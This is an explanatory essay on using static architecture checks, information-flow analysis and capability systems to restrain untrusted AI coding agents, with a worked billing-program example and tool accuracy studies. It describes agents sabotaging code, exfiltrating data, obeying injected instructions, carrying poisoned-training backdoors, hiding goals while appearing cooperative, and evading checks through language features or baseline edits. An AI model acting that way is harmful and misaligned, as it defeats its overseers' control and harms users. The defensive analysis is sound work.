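# Static architecture checks as a safeguard against untrusted AI coding agents

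## What architecture checks do and why an agent might be untrusted

An architecture conformance check automatically compares the dependencies in a program's code with those its design allows. It is a form of static analysis, meaning it reads the code without running it, and it either lists the mismatches or stops the change that introduced them. Software teams use these checks to keep large programs orderly while many people edit them. Much of that editing is now done by AI systems, including coding agents, which read, write and run code over many steps with little human input. The checks might also limit what an agent can do to a codebase when developers can't assume it will behave well. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, showed traces of coding agents by early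 2026.

### Modules, dependencies, layers and gates

A commercial program may run to a million lines of code in thousands of files. Programmers cope by dividing it into modules, which are named parts of the codebase, usually one directory or package each. One module depends on another when its code uses the other's code. *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?* (Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes twelve kinds of dependency, including importing a file, calling a function, inheriting from a type and creating an object. Every dependency has a direction. If the invoicing code calls the storage code, a change to storage can break invoicing, but a change to invoicing leaves storage as it was.

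Many teams arrange their modules in layers, groups that may depend on other groups only in one direction, normally downwards. The teaching text *Layers* traces the idea to the T.H.E. operating system, which Edsger Dijkstra designed in 1968. Strict layering lets each layer use only the one directly below it, while relaxed layering lets it use any lower layer. In both cases, a lower layer may never use a higher one.

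The direction of a dependency depends on which code refers to which. It does not determine information flow, the route that data take through a running program. For example, a low-level network module often has to pass an incoming message up to the code that draws the screen. This is usually done with a callback, a function that the screen code passes down and the network module then calls. The network module contains no reference to the screen code, so every dependency points down even though the data travel up.

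A system's architecture decays without upkeep. In *Foundations for the Study of Software Architecture*, Perry and Wolf (1992) described two kinds of decay, erosion and drift. Erosion comes from violations of the architecture, which they compared to removing load-bearing walls. Drift comes from insensitivity to the architecture, and it obscures the structure, which makes it easier to violate.

A merge gate is one place to stop this. On most teams, programmers do not edit the main copy of the program. They change a separate copy, called a branch, and open a pull request, a proposal to merge the branch into the main copy. The gate is a check that the proposal must pass before the merge. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes the common mechanism, in which a repository's administrators mark certain automated checks as required and GitHub refuses the merge until they pass. Administrators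 are exempt by default, though a setting removes the exemption.

### How a check runs

The method goes back to the reflexion model, which Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, devised to help engineers understand unfamiliar code. An engineer supplies a sketch of the modules with the arrows they expect between them, a list of the dependencies that a tool has extracted from the code, and a map from files to modules. A program then pushes every extracted dependency through the map and compares the result with the sketch. Write H for the set of arrows in the sketch and M for the set of arrows found in the code. The comparison sorts them into three groups:

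- agreements (Murphy and colleagues' word is "convergences"), the arrows in both sets, H ∩ M
- divergences, the arrows in the code that the sketch lacks, M \ H
- absences, the arrows in the sketch that the code lacks, H \ M

Their main example was the virtual-memory part of NetBSD, a version of Unix with about 250,000 lines of code. A developer who knew other Unix systems drew the modules he expected and wrote a seven-line map assigning files to them. The map could be this short because a single line can assign every file whose name contains a given string. The tool compared more than 15,000 function calls with the sketch and displayed the result in twenty seconds. One divergence ran from the file system to the pager, a memory-handling module that the developer had not expected the file system to call. He looked at the calls behind it and concluded that they belonged to an optimisation, so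 the divergence reflected how the code was designed rather than an error.

Later tools let teams enforce the comparison. *A comparison of static architecture compliance checking approaches* (Knodel and Popescu, 2007) compares reflexion models with two approaches built on explicit rules. The parts of a check have hardly changed since then. *Live Architecture Models for Cloud-Native Architecture-as-Code* (2026) describes a typical check by its intended architecture, its facts about the implementation and the mapping between them. In practice, a check has five steps.

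Somebody first has to state the intended design. Feiz Deilami (2026), in *ArchGuard-APR*, describes a prototype that uses language models to repair bugs. There the design is a configuration file, written and reviewed by people, that assigns modules to components and lists the permitted dependencies. ArchUnit, a widely used library for the Java language, instead has programmers write each rule as a short test. Most of its rules take the form "classes that X should Y", where X picks out some of the code and Y is a condition on it. A rule in that style might read:

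```java
noClasses().that().resideInAPackage("..reports..")
    .should().dependOnClassesThat().resideInAPackage("..gateway..");
```

The two dots stand for any number of enclosing packages. The rule forbids code in the reports package from depending on code in the gateway package.

The next step is to map files to modules. In the rule above, the package names show which module each file belongs to, but many codebases are less tidy. When an engineer at Microsoft applied reflexion models to Excel, his map grew to almost 1,000 entries. Jabeen and colleagues note that such maps are often missing, incomplete or laborious to maintain, and they trained neural networks to extend a small hand-made sample to the rest of the files. Their best model's score, effectively the percentage of files placed correctly, averaged 92.2, so roughly one file in thirteen landed in the wrong module and would be checked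 against the wrong rules. Files that belong to no module are another problem. Murphy and colleagues let engineers leave out whatever did not interest them, which is sensible for someone exploring. Feiz Deilami treats the whole report as invalid if there are unassigned modules, because checking only some of the modules could create false confidence.

A tool then extracts the dependencies from the source text or, as ArchUnit does, from the compiled program. This step can fail unnoticed. Zhang (2026), in *Architectural Debt Enforcement under Incomplete Observation*, points out that an empty list of violations may mean that the code contains none, or that the scan skipped a file, met an expression it could not interpret, or examined an out-of-date copy. Zhang therefore gives the check three possible outcomes: accept, reject, and a separate failure when the scan cannot show that it observed the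 relevant code.

The fourth step is the comparison itself, and old codebases complicate it. A new rule often meets hundreds or thousands of existing violations, according to ArchUnit's documentation. Ghimire and Damian examined 184 dependency rules that developers had written into instruction files for coding agents, and confirmed that the code broke 33 of them on the day the developers wrote them down. The usual answer is a baseline, a stored list of old violations that the check tolerates. Zhang writes the decision as set arithmetic. If E is the set of dependencies observed, P the set of prohibited ones and B the baseline, then the new violations are

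N = (E ∩ P) \ B

and the check rejects the change whenever N contains anything. After each accepted change the baseline shrinks to the old violations that still exist, so a violation that somebody has repaired cannot come back under its former permission. Simpler schemes let more through. A gate that only counts violations misses the replacement of one by another, and a baseline that never shrinks allows a repaired violation to return. On 480 test changes that Zhang constructed, the shrinking baseline gave the expected answer every time, the fixed list 420 times and the count 360 times. Those results presuppose that the scan found the dependency in the first place.

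Last, the tool reports the violation or blocks the change. When a rule fails, ArchUnit prints the rule in words, the method that broke it, the method it called and the line number. A failure on a programmer's own machine is advisory, but a failure in a check required for merging keeps the change out of the main codebase.

### A billing program

A small billing program, for example, might have five modules. Web shows pages to customers, Invoicing works out what each customer owes, Storage keeps the records, Reports produces summaries, and Gateway exchanges messages with outside services such as a payment provider. Only Gateway reaches the network. The five modules form 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs, and the design allows a dependency in five of them.

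| May use → | Web | Invoicing | Storage | Reports | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | – | yes | no | yes | no |
| Invoicing | no | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Storage | no | no | – | no | no |
| Reports | no | no | no | – | no |
| Gateway | no | no | no | no | – |

Suppose a manager asks for summaries in several currencies, and a coding agent makes Reports call Gateway to fetch exchange rates. The tool extracts the call, and the map turns it into the pair Reports to Gateway. That pair is one of the fifteen prohibited pairs and the baseline is empty, so N has one member and the gate rejects the change. The agent may have had a good reason for the call, but the check examines only dependencies, so a person has to decide whether to amend the design or ask for a different solution.

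Now suppose an edit inside Invoicing makes it compute totals wrongly but adds no dependency. E is unchanged and N is empty, so the change passes. The tool is working as designed, because it doesn't check invoice arithmetic. Feiz Deilami likewise argues that, for repaired code, conforming to the architecture is no substitute for behaving correctly. Tests that run the program and check its totals might catch the mistake.

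The table's twenty pairs also leave out the sentence that matters most for security, "Only Gateway reaches the network," because network access comes from a library outside the program. The team needs an extra rule that only Gateway may import that library. Ghimire and Damian illustrate a rule of this form, in which only a single directory may import a database client. Without the extra rule, nothing enforces the network restriction. Even with it, Invoicing's permission to use Gateway covers any data that Invoicing passes along, wherever Gateway sends them.

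### Four causes of distrust

An agent is untrusted when the people deploying it do not assume it will behave well. They can decide to treat it this way without any evidence that it has misbehaved. A harmful change could have any of four causes, and in some of them nobody intends harm.

Plain error is presumably the most common reason to distrust an agent. The International AI Safety Report 2026 counts flawed code among the malfunctions of general-purpose AI, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Agents have particular trouble with architecture because, as Ghimire and Damian observe, they start each session with no memory of how the system fits together. Ghimire and Damian also compared 7,480 commits (recorded changes to code) in projects with written dependency rules. Commits with visible traces of an agent broke a rule 0.29% of the time,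 compared with 0.16% for other commits. There were only 14 breaks in all, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The agent may also follow injected instructions. It reads bug reports, web pages and other people's code, and a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only consider. A stranger who hides a command in a bug report may get the agent to carry it out. Feiz Deilami's prototype therefore treats issue text, the source code under repair, tool output and the model's patches as untrusted.

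Poisoned training data compromises a model before the coding session begins. Someone plants material in the data so that the model writes ordinary code until some condition appears, then writes harmful code. This can happen even when the user is honest and every input in the session is clean.

Training may also have left the agent with goals that conflict with those of the people it works for, and it may pursue them while appearing to cooperate. This is the most speculative of the causes. ASIS International describes the broader worry, loss of control over AI systems, as hypothesised, though *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) has a separate heading for assessing that risk.

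Harmful changes also differ in what they do. Sabotage is a change intended to make software cause harm or fail. Exfiltration is sending data to an unauthorised place. The wrong totals in Invoicing are an error if the agent misread the tax rules and sabotage if it meant to overcharge customers, though the two edits could be identical. Sabotage of this kind can be in any module and needs no new connection. Exfiltration needs a way out, so structural rules can do more to restrict it. If the network rule holds, the finished billing program can send customer records over the network only through Gateway. However, an agent that can run commands might send data away during its working session without writing any code to do it, and no check on the submitted change would catch that.

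### From accidents to adversaries

AI control refers to safeguards meant to keep outcomes acceptable even if the AI works against its overseers, so they cannot depend on its cooperation. They include limiting what the AI can reach, monitoring what it does, and reviewing what it produces. In *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, miclchen contrasts this approach with arguments that a model is incapable of serious harm, which become harder to sustain as models improve. Someone making a control argument accepts that the model may have dangerous abilities and must show that harm will not follow in the setting where people use it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued largely this way in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, where it examined nine pathways to catastrophic harm and claimed meaningful but incomplete assurance on each.

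That condition is hard to meet for an architecture check, which depends on more than its rules. By default, ArchUnit keeps its baseline in plain text files, which teams can store alongside the code. GitHub lets anyone with write permission set the result of a check, unless administrators have named the one application whose result counts. These defaults are reasonable among colleagues. Zhang states the assumption needed for an agent: it may change ordinary source code but must have no authority over the policy, the baseline or the program that runs the check. Those components belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly and stay unaltered for the safeguard to hold.

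The people who devised these checks were concerned with accidental decay. Perry and Wolf wrote about systems that grow brittle as they evolve. Murphy and colleagues stated that their approach was "not intended to specify or enforce a desired structure." Newer work with agents mostly addresses the same problem. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) read OpenAI's account of a layered codebase that agents maintain, judged that all its measures served internal quality and maintainability, and noted that it lacked any verification of what the program does. Feiz Deilami comes closer to addressing hostile code by calling generated patches untrusted, but the evaluation completed only four runs, all of which produced invalid patches, so it offers no evidence about hostile ones.

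Using the checks against a hostile author therefore needs justification. A careless author breaks a rule because they forgot it or never read it, regardless of what the tool can detect, so a tool that finds most dependencies will probably catch most of these accidents. An author who means harm and knows the rules can look for a change that breaks none of them. Malicious pull requests do occur, including one in July 2026, and a detection rate measured on accidents may be a poor predictor of how well a check would work against them.

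The argument for these checks is that a rule removes options even from an adversary who knows it. If only Gateway can reach the network, a reviewer worried about leaks has one exit to watch instead of five. The benefit depends partly on whether the analysis is sound, meaning that under stated assumptions it misses no case of the property it checks. Even a sound analysis would not catch the wrong totals in Invoicing, because they break no dependency rule.

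## What static rules can and cannot guarantee in theory

When an architecture check passes, it establishes a fact about the dependencies that a tool extracted from the code. A team that distrusts its coding agent needs a fact about the running program. To connect the two, let A be the set of dependencies the design allows, S the set the tool finds, and R the set that can occur when the program runs, on any input. The check tests whether

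S ⊆ A

which means that every member of S also belongs to A. The team wants to know that R ⊆ A. This follows if R ⊆ S, because then R ⊆ S ⊆ A. The condition R ⊆ S is soundness. Without it, R may contain a dependency that is in neither S nor A, which is a false negative, a real violation that the tool does not report.

A baseline B weakens the conclusion further, because a pass then means that S ⊆ A ∪ B. Even with a sound tool, the team can conclude only that R ⊆ A ∪ B.

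### Rice's theorem and approximation

A tool can check whether a file imports the gateway package by reading the file's text. Whether Reports will ever call Gateway during a run depends on the program's behaviour, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no tool can determine this correctly for every program. The theorem covers any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) proves a special case in a few lines. The proof assumes a tool that can always determine whether a variable keeps the same value throughout a run. The tool is given a program that sets a variable to 17, runs some other program, and changes the variable to 18 if that other program finishes. The variable stays at 17 exactly when the other program runs forever, so the tool could determine whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved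 that no program can do that. The same argument applies to dependencies if a call from Reports to Gateway replaces the change to 18.

Møller and Schwartzbach also show that no tool can decide whether a program may fail, even if every program it is given is certain to finish. Very short programs can be hard too. One of their examples tests whether the cubes of three integers add up to 42. Whether any input passes was an open problem from 1954 until 2019, when a search found one after more than a million hours of computing.

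The theorem still allows tools that err only by reporting too many dependencies or only by reporting too few. An over-approximation reports everything in R plus some dependencies that can never occur. A common way to get one is to treat every call in the text as possible, whether or not the program can reach it. Such a tool reports the call from Reports to Gateway in the program built for the proof, which is at worst a false alarm. An under-approximation reports only part of R. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that reported all twenty pairs in the billing program would be sound but useless. The engineering problem is to stay sound while raising few false alarms.

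Many real analyses make both kinds of error at once. *GoLeash* (Cesarano, Monperrus and Natella, 2025) describes this for Go packages. An analysis may count file and network functions that a particular installation never uses, while missing operations that the program reaches through the language's more dynamic features.

### Language features that hide dependencies

To find dependencies between functions, a tool builds a call graph, a map of which functions may call which others. Often the text names the target of a call. Where the program picks the target as it runs, as with a callback, a tool can stay sound by including every candidate. That works only if the tool can list the candidates, and several common language features make this difficult:

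- Reflection lets a program look up code by a name that it works out during the run, so the name may appear nowhere in the text.
- Native code is machine code, often compiled from a different language, which a tool built for the main language usually cannot read.
- Dynamic loading brings in code during the run that was not present when the tool did its reading.
- Generated code comes from another program or from the running program itself, so the tool may see the generator without seeing what it produces.

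*Defensive Points-To Analysis*, a paper on working out which objects a variable may refer to, lists much the same obstacles to full soundness. A tool that encounters one of these language features could assume that anything might happen, which would keep it sound but produce too many false alarms. Most tools instead assume that little or nothing happens. The 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* reported that its signatories knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that avoided deliberately unsound choices. It proposed the word "soundy" for tools that over-approximate most of a language and knowingly under-approximate a few features.

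The manifesto also argued that many uses of static analysis, including security analysis, can tolerate these gaps. That argument is reasonable for a tool meant to catch accidental mistakes, but it is much weaker when the code's author is untrusted, because the gaps are well known to experts and involve documented language features.

The size of the gap depends on the language. *Call Graph Soundness in Android Static Analysis* (2024) cites a study by Ali and colleagues in which the analyses produced sound call graphs for Scala and OCaml but not for Python, Ruby, Groovy and Clojure. Those four languages rely heavily on reflection and on calls whose targets are set only at run time. A team therefore can't assume that a guarantee in one language holds in another just because the rules look the same.

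Call graph tools usually don't warn users when they fail to analyze a construct, so users may be overconfident about the result, as Rafieian, Hicks and Wei (2026) point out in *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph Analysis*. Their system, CGRizz, finds the places in a tool's code where this happens and inserts warnings there. They also gave CGRizz's reports to a coding agent and asked it to rewrite programs so that the tools could analyze them. The agent removed 30 of 47 targeted problems without breaking the programs.

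Warnings of this kind make a stricter gate possible. Let U be the set of constructs in a program that the tool cannot resolve. The gate could accept a change only if S ⊆ A and U is empty. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a gate, because the gate may reject harmless programs. But for the guarantee to hold, the tool must recognise every construct it cannot follow, and the team must be willing to do without those constructs. The second condition is hard to meet. According to the manifesto, the difficult features are nearly ubiquitous, and almost all JavaScript programs above a certain size run text as code.

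### Permitted dependencies and the data they carry

Suppose the tool is sound and the billing program passes. The design allows direct dependencies in five of the twenty ordered pairs of modules. Chains of allowed dependencies add two more pairs, because Web may use Invoicing, which may use Storage and Gateway. Storage to Gateway is not among these seven pairs, so the storage code cannot invoke the gateway code, even indirectly.

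Customer records can leave through Gateway even though no chain of dependencies runs from Storage to Gateway. Invoicing legitimately uses both modules when it reads a customer's record from Storage and then asks Gateway to collect a payment. A call carries data in both directions, since the caller passes arguments and gets a result back. A bound on where data might go must therefore count each allowed dependency in both directions. The five modules then form one connected group, and data could in principle pass between all twenty ordered pairs.

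Access control, an older security mechanism, has the same gap. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) observes that access control restricts the release of information but not what happens to it afterwards. To protect a file completely this way, its owner would have to grant access only to programs that will not leak it, and access control cannot identify those programs. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern case, in which an agent is allowed both to read a private file and to call a language model hosted by an outside company. The agent leaks the file if it passes the contents to that model.

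### Information-flow analysis

Taint tracking is the simplest analysis that follows data. It marks data from chosen sources, such as customer records, and reports when marked data can reach chosen destinations, such as a network message. Most taint trackers follow explicit flows, in which the program copies a value or computes another value from it. Data can also escape through an implicit flow, in which a secret determines which branch of the program runs. If Invoicing sent one message for customers in debt and a different message for everyone else, an observer could learn who was in debt even though neither message contained any part of a record.

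Noninterference is a stronger property that covers both kinds of flow. It requires that confidential inputs have no effect on public outputs. Let P be the program, and write s₁ ~ s₂ when two states agree on everything public. Noninterference then requires, for every pair of starting states,

if s₁ ~ s₂, then P(s₁) ~ P(s₂).

For example, suppose Invoicing fetches exchange rates through Gateway. If two runs differ only in the customers' card numbers, the requests for exchange rates must be identical.

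*Filament* (Ching, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the usual way to enforce this, which goes back to work by Dorothy Denning. Every piece of data carries a label, and the labels are ordered from public up to most secret. The analysis also keeps a label for the current point in the program, which rises inside any branch that depends on a secret and falls again afterwards. The analysis allows a value to be assigned to a variable if the value's label and the current point's label are both no more secret than the variable's. Checking the value's label stops explicit flows, and checking the current point's label stops implicit ones.

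Monitoring a program as it runs cannot fully replace this static analysis. If a secret determines whether a public variable changes, an observer learns something about the secret even when the variable stays the same, but that run contains no assignment for a monitor to detect. Sabelfeld and Myers describe confidentiality as a property of the set of possible executions, which a static analysis can consider together.

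One drawback of this stronger property is that useful programs have to break it. Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, give the example of password checking, where the answer "wrong password" reveals a little about the right one. Invoicing likewise has to send payment details to the payment provider. Such programs need declassification, a deliberate exception that lets specified secret data out. Each exception may release more than the programmer intended. Zdancewic and Myers proposed a condition called robust declassification, under which an attacker who can influence the system learns no more than one who can only watch it. An agent that edits the code around an exception has a good deal of influence, so that code would need close review.

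Another problem is label creep, the tendency of labels to rise until almost everything counts as secret. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured it in simulated groups of AI agents that exchanged data while using tools. An agent that received sensitive data was itself labeled sensitive from then on. Label creep was less severe in denser networks because data passed through fewer intermediaries, although these networks also had more links to monitor. Even an ideal layout, with direct links exactly where each task needed them, did not stop the spread. They conclude that systems need declassification as well as good design. Labels inside a program can be more precise than labels on whole agents, so the size of the effect may be different in ordinary code, but ordinary code also needs declassification.

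Somebody also has to write the labels. In *Sound Enforcement of Dynamic Release Information Flow Policy* (2026), which deals with rules that change as a program runs, programmers supply them all by hand. This was manageable in the case studies but may become harder in large codebases. Ching and colleagues reduced the work with a Rust library that needs no compiler changes. Rewriting five applications with it avoided 12 declassifications and unchecked operations present in versions that used an earlier library, Cocoon. Unchecked operations bypass the analysis, so a team using the library to check code from an untrusted author would have to forbid them or inspect every one.

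The analysis remains approximate, because confidentiality is undecidable too. A typical checker rejects a program that writes a secret-dependent value to a public variable and immediately overwrites it with zero, although nothing leaks. The guarantee also covers only what the attacker model includes. Timing and power use can leak information from a program that satisfies the formal definition. Rafieian and colleagues note that a taint tracker may also overlook a leak if its call graph lacks the relevant call.

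### Sabotage without a new dependency

Exfiltration through the finished program needs a way to send data out, but sabotage, such as the wrong totals in Invoicing, may need no new dependency. Sabelfeld and Myers attribute this difference to integrity, the assurance that data are correct and come from proper sources. An analysis can stop untrusted data from flowing into trusted places, just as it can protect confidentiality by stopping secrets from flowing out. But a program can also damage integrity with no outside interaction, "simply by computing data incorrectly." Strong enforcement of integrity therefore requires a proof that the program is correct. For Invoicing, that would mean stating every tax and discount rule precisely enough for a machine to use, then proving that the code follows them. A dependency rule takes far less work because it requires neither the specification nor the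 proof.

Designers of related defences state the same limit. Cesarano and colleagues built a system that stops Go packages from performing operations outside their normal set. They exclude from its scope logic errors and weakened input checks that use no new operation. Odersky and colleagues exclude the correctness of an agent's results from their guarantees.

The asymmetry between sabotage and exfiltration has exceptions. Some sabotage needs a new dependency. For example, to delete customer records through Storage, Reports would have to use a module that the design forbids it to use, and a sound check would catch the attempt. Sabotage can also enable exfiltration, for instance by weakening an input check that an outsider later exploits. Exfiltration through a permitted channel adds no new dependency.

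### Capabilities in place of ambient authority

In most programming languages, any module can open a file or a network connection by calling the standard library. *PermRust* (Gehring, Rehms and Tschorsch, 2025) calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that code exercises without its user having explicitly selected it. The rule that only Gateway may import the network library restricts a power that the language still gives to every module, so any use the tool misses will still work.

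A capability system has the opposite default, so a module can perform a privileged operation only if it holds a capability, a value that grants the power to do so. In the object-capability model, the capability is a reference to an object. According to *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019), an object may have such a reference from the start, get one by creating the other object, or receive one from an object that already holds it.

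An object can pass a capability to another object only if it already has access to both the recipient and the capability. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses this rule to show that capabilities can confine code. Under the rule, a transfer cannot connect two objects that had no path between them before. Checking that no path joins a group of objects to the rest is therefore enough to confirm that the group is confined.

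Suppose the billing program gives its only network capability to Gateway at startup. No code in Reports can then open a connection by itself. But Invoicing holds references to both Reports and Gateway, so it could pass Gateway to Reports. Gateway could also pass its network capability to Invoicing. To rule out both transfers, a reviewer would have to read Invoicing and Gateway carefully. The review is smaller than before, but it is still necessary because the modules are connected.

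Odersky and colleagues name three properties that a language needs if capabilities are to restrain code written by an untrusted agent. The first is capability safety, which means that code can neither forge a capability nor hide that it needs one. This depends on memory safety, since code that can write to arbitrary memory could forge a capability. Gehring and colleagues add that the language must protect the internals of objects and restrict global variables, because a module could use a global variable to pick up a capability that it was never given.

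Capability completeness means that every safety-relevant effect requires a capability, except effects that the system confines at run time. Without completeness, a program may be able to reach the network without a capability, even if network capabilities are unforgeable. *Vx* (2026), which presents a new language, reports that the older languages Joe-E and Wyvern remove every path to the operating system that bypasses a capability. Vx still lets trusted code call the operating system directly, but an audit option lists the code that does.

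Local purity means that the type system can limit a particular computation to a stated set of capabilities, which may be empty. This property addresses the flow of data. Odersky and colleagues keep secret data in a sealed container and let the agent process the contents only with functions that hold no capabilities. Such a function can summarise a customer's record but cannot send it anywhere, and the summary goes back into a sealed container. In the billing program, an agent could compute totals from sealed records without being able to extract their contents.

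A restricted form of Scala 3 implements the three properties and has been tested on agents under attack. It bans reflection and unchecked type conversions, among other constructs that would undermine the analysis. But the guarantee doesn't cover leaks through timing, and once the agent starts an external program, safety depends on a list of permitted commands.

### The trusted base

All of these guarantees depend on the trusted base, which for an architecture check includes the rules and the baseline. If either allows too much, even a sound tool will enforce the wrong design.

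The check depends just as much on the mapping from files to modules. If the mapping wrongly assigns a Reports file to Gateway, the check treats that file's calls to Gateway as calls within one module and has no pair to compare with A.

The tool must detect the violations it is meant to detect in the code that will actually run. Sabelfeld and Myers warn that a check inside a compiler requires trust in both the part that checks the source and the part that generates the machine code. They favour analysing code as close as possible to what the computer executes. ArchUnit partly does this by reading compiled Java, but a later build step could still change or add code. The gate must test the exact version that the team is about to merge and reject it if the result is missing. Preventing the agent from editing any of these components depends on repository permissions.

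Capability systems have a trusted base too. Odersky and colleagues list the compiler, the capability library, the runtime that executes the checked code and, where it is used, a local language model that handles secret data. Library code that a programmer has marked as safe must also be trusted, because it is exempt from the normal restrictions. The reusable part they wrote is about 1,000 lines, short enough for a careful person to read, but few teams could review the compiler and the runtime as carefully.

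## How much the tools detect when tested

A check covers only the dependencies its tool finds, and most practical tools miss some. In *The accuracy of dependency analysis in static architecture compliance checking*, Pruijt, Köppe and colleagues (2016) ran ten conformance tools on Java code whose dependencies were already known. The tools reported 77% of those dependencies on average.

### Ten tools and 34 types of dependency

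The test code contains 34 types of dependency. In 25 of them, one class uses another directly, through a call, a variable, inheritance, a declared type, an annotation or an import. In the other nine, the first class depends on the second through an intermediate class. The test manual, *Accuracy Test of Software Architecture Compliance Checking Tools* (2015), describes 64 small classes that each break a rule, 34 of them directly and 30 indirectly. For each class, the tester records whether the tool detected the dependency and whether it reported the violation, since a tool might do only one. Copies of the classes sit in packages that no rule restricts, so any violation reported there is a false alarm.

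The designers moved variable declarations into a shared parent class so that each test class would contain little besides the one type of dependency it tests. In ordinary code, a programmer who makes Reports call Gateway will usually also import a Gateway class and declare a variable of that type. A tool that misses the call may still report the import, which is enough to fail the rule. A tool might therefore catch well over 77% of the prohibited pairs of modules when the violations are accidental.

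The tools did not detect a larger share of individual dependencies in real code. In a second test, on the open-source mind-mapping program FreeMind, the ten tools reported an average of 72% of the dependencies within one module. Their results varied widely, and all of them had room to improve. Pruijt and colleagues identified ten types of dependency that were hard to detect and counted how often these occur in five open-source systems, to show that the gaps matter in practice.

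The average also gives a harmless miss the same weight as a dangerous one. An import that a Java class never uses has no effect when the program runs, so little is lost if the tool overlooks it, but a missed call to a network library could hide how data leaves the system. A team choosing a tool for security therefore needs to know which types of dependency it misses, which the overall score doesn't show.

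The 77% figure describes tools from around 2015 and applies only to Java. An earlier version of the test covered seven tools in 2013. Anyone relying on a current tool would do better to run the test again than to use the old figure, which is not very hard because the test code and score forms are public.

### Systems that the tools could not check

The benchmark came with rules, a mapping and code that compiled, but companies often lack some of these. For *Introduction of Static Quality Analysis in Small and Medium-Sized Software Enterprises* (2016), Gleirscher, Golubitskiy and colleagues worked with five firms near Munich in 2010 and 2011. They tried to check five systems of roughly 100,000 to 560,000 lines and succeeded with two.

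Two of the other systems had no description of their architecture. One was OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system. The participating firm thought that writing and maintaining a description for it was not worthwhile. The other was the largest of the five systems. Its owner had taken it over from an organisation that documented no architecture, and the owner thought it was too late to start.

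The remaining system connected its components only at run time, using configuration files that the tool did not read, so the tool found no static dependencies between the components. A gate that only checks for prohibited dependencies would have passed this system every time. Zhang's third outcome, a failure for incomplete observation, is meant to catch this situation.

The tool, ConQAT, also did not detect dependencies on components that existed only in compiled form, so no rule about those components could work. In the billing program, this might disable the most important rule, that only Gateway may import the network library, because libraries often arrive compiled. ArchUnit reads compiled code, so it would not have this problem.

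On the two systems where the check worked, understanding the design took up to a day, setting up the model took less than an hour, and each run took less than ten seconds. In three successive versions of the first system, which had 12 components and 20 rules, the tool found 5, 9 and 8 prohibited dependencies between classes. In three versions of the second, which had 14 components and 9 rules, it found 0, 1 and 4. Gleirscher and colleagues had no independent list of violations to compare these results with, so nobody knows how many the tool missed.

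A team without a full set of rules could try to infer violations from the program's history. *Heuristics for Discovering Architectural Violations* (Maffort, Valente and colleagues, 2013) presents ArchLint, a tool for this that needs only a list of components and the past revisions of the code. ArchLint flags a dependency if few classes in a component have it and programmers have often removed similar ones. It also flags dependencies that run against the main direction of use between two components.

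Maffort and colleagues tested ArchLint on a Brazilian university's administrative system with 1,852 classes. The system's senior architect judged every warning and also reviewed all the dependencies between classes, so they could count the violations ArchLint missed. ArchLint found 96.2% of the prohibited dependencies, and 46.7% of its warnings of all kinds were correct. But they had tuned its thresholds on this same system. They also tested it on four open-source systems, and in those that had violations, it found between 16.2% and 93.1% of them. ArchLint's reliance on past corrections is a particular weakness for security, because two of its three tests for prohibited dependencies cannot detect a violation the first time somebody makes it.

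### Files in the wrong module

Even a complete list of dependencies is of limited use if the tool assigns files to the wrong modules. The best model that Jabeen and colleagues trained assigned an average of 92.2% of files to the correct module. Its accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 97.1% on six Java systems and from 83.6% to 89.5% on four systems in C or C++. On the largest system, the Chrome browser, with 18,343 files in 69 modules, its accuracy of 89.5% left about 1,900 files in the wrong module.

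The effect on a check may be larger than that suggests, because a dependency has two ends. If the errors on Chrome were independent of one another, the chance of having both ends in the right module would be

0.895 × 0.895 ≈ 0.80

so about one dependency in five would have at least one end misplaced. Real errors probably cluster, which would change the figure. A misplaced file also doesn't always change the verdict, since the right module and the wrong one may have the same permissions. When it does, the result can be a false alarm or a miss.

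The models do worse on small modules. Besides overall accuracy, Jabeen and colleagues computed a score for each module, which falls when the model leaves out files that belong there or adds files that don't. They then averaged these scores with equal weight, so a module of three files counts as much as one of three thousand. The best model averaged 83.5 out of 100. On Bash, a widely used command-line program, it averaged 69.4, even though it placed 87.9% of the files correctly. This is a problem for a security rule because the module with the privileged job, such as Gateway, may contain only a handful of files.

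Creating the reference mapping for Chrome by hand took roughly two years of collaboration with its developers. The models require far less manual work. They start from a labelled sample of 5% of the files (at least 30 and at most about 200) and infer where the rest belong from directories, names in the code and dependencies. An agent that adds new files supplies all of that evidence itself, so a team that distrusts the agent should have a person confirm where each new file belongs.

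### General bug finders

Conformance tools examine only dependencies. General static analysers look for patterns that suggest programming mistakes or security flaws, so they might catch sabotage that adds no dependency. In the Munich study, an analyser flagged three number conversions in one firm's corporate controlling system that lost precision during a division in the accounting calculations. The firm agreed that they were critical. An error of this kind could easily produce the wrong totals in Invoicing.

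Only nine findings across all five systems were generally agreed to be critical, while the same exercise produced 1,243 warnings about overly complex methods in the three Java systems alone. Many of the findings the firms received had no bearing on whether the program worked.

*An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Habib and colleagues in which static analysers found only 4.5% of the faults in Defects4J, a collection of real faults from Java programs. According to Cui and colleagues, studies of this kind attribute most misses to faults that no rule targets or that are specific to the program's subject matter.

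The 4.5% figure covers faults of every sort, so it does not measure how well the tools detect security flaws in particular. A tool built for one class of vulnerability may do much better on that class. The figure is still a reason for caution about using a general analyser to look for sabotage, which could take the form of almost any fault.

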